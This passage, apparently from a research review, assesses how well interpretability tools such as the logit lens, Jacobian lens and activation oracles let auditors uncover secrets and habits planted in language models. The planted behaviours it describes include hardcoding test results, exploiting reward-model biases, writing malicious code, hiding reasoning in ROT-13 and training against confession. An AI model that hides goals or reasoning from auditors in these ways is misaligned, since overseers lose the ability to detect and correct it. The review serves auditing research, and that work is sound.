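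The setup may have disadvantaged the lens. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it at layer 50 to fifty generic prompts, and there is no obvious reason for a model that flatters only Anthropic researchers to represent those researchers while discussing something else. The auditor could also fail to act on good evidence. When it investigated a model that cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, sparse-autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, yet the auditor kept asking generic questions. A person working from a list of suggestive words could make the same mistake.

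Other tools that read activations sometimes helped this auditor. In the models that had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents and had the milder training against confession, the auditor uncovered this habit in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with sparse-autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in sentences. Across the models with the more effective training against confession, though, the auditor did slightly worse on average with tools that used the model's internals than with chat alone.

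Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports more encouraging results, using the Jacobian lens instead of the logit lens. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), the readings included "reward" and "bias". In a model inclined to write malicious code, they included "secretly" and "trick". The Anthropic researchers knew what each model had learned, so they could easily recognise these words as important. Someone without that knowledge might think "bias" referred to prejudice or statistics.

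### The same habit, trained in different ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked how much such results depend on how researchers plant the secret. They planted three harmless habits in two models of about a billion parameters each: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the amount of training so that all versions of a habit showed it about equally often.

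They applied the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to differences between the original and the trained model. They scored each reading by the total probability of habit-related tokens among its top hundred. To see how high irrelevant readings could score, they also had each habit's judge score readings from models with the other habits. Many of the logit lens's scores were no higher than this noise level. Scores above it varied widely between training methods, and a method that made one habit easy to read could make another hard to read. Repeating the training for the cake facts with the data in a different order changed the scores much less, so the variation between methods is probably not random.

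In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the habit into the data of one of the model's normal training stages. This usually made the habit harder to detect with activation oracles and steering, although the logit lens was an exception for Italian food. The researchers also trained 96 models on answers written by the first set or by models instructed to show the habit. With activation oracles, a blind auditor identified the habit 16.3 percent of the time in models trained on the first set's answers, compared with 41.1 percent in the directly trained models. The lens results showed a similar trend on the smaller selection the researchers tested.

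The judge for the lenses already knew the habit and only had to recognise related tokens. That is easier than guessing the habit, which makes the weak results more discouraging. The study cannot show whether questioning the models would have worked better. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the models' answers to unrelated prompts revealed almost nothing, and left out a group of models whose answers gave the habit away.

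### Calculations and coded reasoning

The hidden content can also be a step in a calculation. Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of text, producing a few vectors before they answer and feeding them back in as if they were tokens. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a small model of this kind that produces six vectors and solves three-step maths problems. For example, if a team of 3 gains 5 members and each member then recruits 2 more, the model has to find 8 and then 16 before it can answer 24. The researchers found that the third and fifth vectors stored the two intermediate values, and the logit lens displayed them.

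They also used activation patching, so this finding doesn't depend on the lens alone. That matters because *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that such models often don't need these vectors. On logical reasoning problems, the models could give the same answers with no reasoning vectors. A correct number in a readout could therefore come from a calculation that doesn't affect the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same criticism of claims about these models that are based only on readouts.

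In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its reasoning in ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along, so that "gold" becomes "tbyq". They report that the logit lens translated the encoded reasoning effectively. ROT-13 is easy to decode by hand, but using the lens did not require knowing the code. The lens probably worked because the model represented the ordinary words before encoding them.

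Both experiments favour the lens, because small numbers and common words are usually single tokens and because the hidden reasoning replaced reasoning that the model could have written out in text.

### Are planted secrets too easy to read?

One objection is that a single-word secret favours a method that returns words, and the results support this. The logit lens doubled success on a single word, helped moderately with gender, lowered the score on a whole instruction in ordinary conversations, and helped little with habits. The neighbour search recovered some of the instruction, so this limit does not apply equally to every method that returns tokens.

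A more serious objection, which Minder and colleagues raise against their own results, is that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces. When they added ordinary text to the training data, even one part in ten noticeably weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2. They also found that the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model left few traces or none. Similarly, in an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models for the word and gender tests without unrelated conversations, and the readings of the secret word were unrealistically good.

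Their later results are also the best evidence against this objection. After they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data, the logit lens still raised success at identifying the word from 42 to 84 percent. Minder and colleagues were looking for a trace that appears in any text, whereas these readings came from conversations in which the model was giving hints about the word. A model has to represent a secret in some form to give hints about it, however it learned the secret. In this case that form resembled a token vector, though it need not have.

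Szablewski and colleagues found that adding an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably hide the habit. With activation oracles, it lowered success substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four, although the logit lens tended to do worse. These results may differ from Minder's partly because of how well the models learned their secrets. In one of Minder's models, the traces faded quickly as unrelated data increased, but so did the model's tendency to treat the false facts as true. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the habit constant.

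Planting a secret can also change a model in unintended ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* warns that the training may make a model less coherent and less capable, and so less like the models people use. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking general ability and the naturalness of outputs and activations, as well as the planted behaviour. It lists Szablewski and colleagues among those who reported only on the planted behaviour. Two models that show a habit equally often may therefore still differ in other ways.

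Prefilling's success may also be specific to today's model organisms. *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot, but I’m somewhat skeptical* predicts that more capable models will learn to notice prefilling and resist it. If so, reading activations could become more valuable even if the methods for reading them don't improve. But future models may also become harder to read.

### What to expect in a model nobody has altered

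None of these percentages estimates how often the logit lens would reveal something unknown in an ordinary model. If the model is using a concept at the position being read, and that concept has its own token, the 84 percent result for secret words gives some reason to expect the concept near the top of the list. That figure is optimistic, though, because the auditor knew it was looking for one word and the researchers had tuned their methods on examples with known answers. For finding a general habit, the AuditBench results suggest that the logit lens will add little to an ordinary conversation with the model.

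The control with the original model shows what an unhelpful list can do. It contained no trace of the secret, yet it lowered the auditor's success on the word from 42.1 to 19.4 percent, because the auditor took irrelevant words seriously. Suppose a useful list leads to the right answer 84 percent of the time and a useless one 19.4 percent. If p is the share of lists that are useful, the lens helps on average only when

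84p + 19.4(1 − p) > 42.1

which requires p to be above about 35 percent. A careful person would probably be harder to mislead than a 4-billion-parameter auditor, which would lower the threshold. But nobody knows p for an unaltered model, where there may be no secret to find.

When the researchers asked the model directly for its secret word, the auditor using the lens missed the word 96 percent of the time, even though the model had learned it and could give hints about it. Failing to find a secret with the lens on a few prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a model doesn't have one.

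Comparing two versions is promising in one realistic situation, when someone has trained an openly available model further on a narrow subject and the original is still available. Minder and colleagues found traces of the narrow training even when they compared the finished model with its base version, so the difference also included all the chat training. In models adapted to a broader field, such as medicine, the traces were weaker but still partly readable. An outside auditor may not have the earlier versions that a model's developer often has, and Szablewski and colleagues generally got worse results without a reference model.
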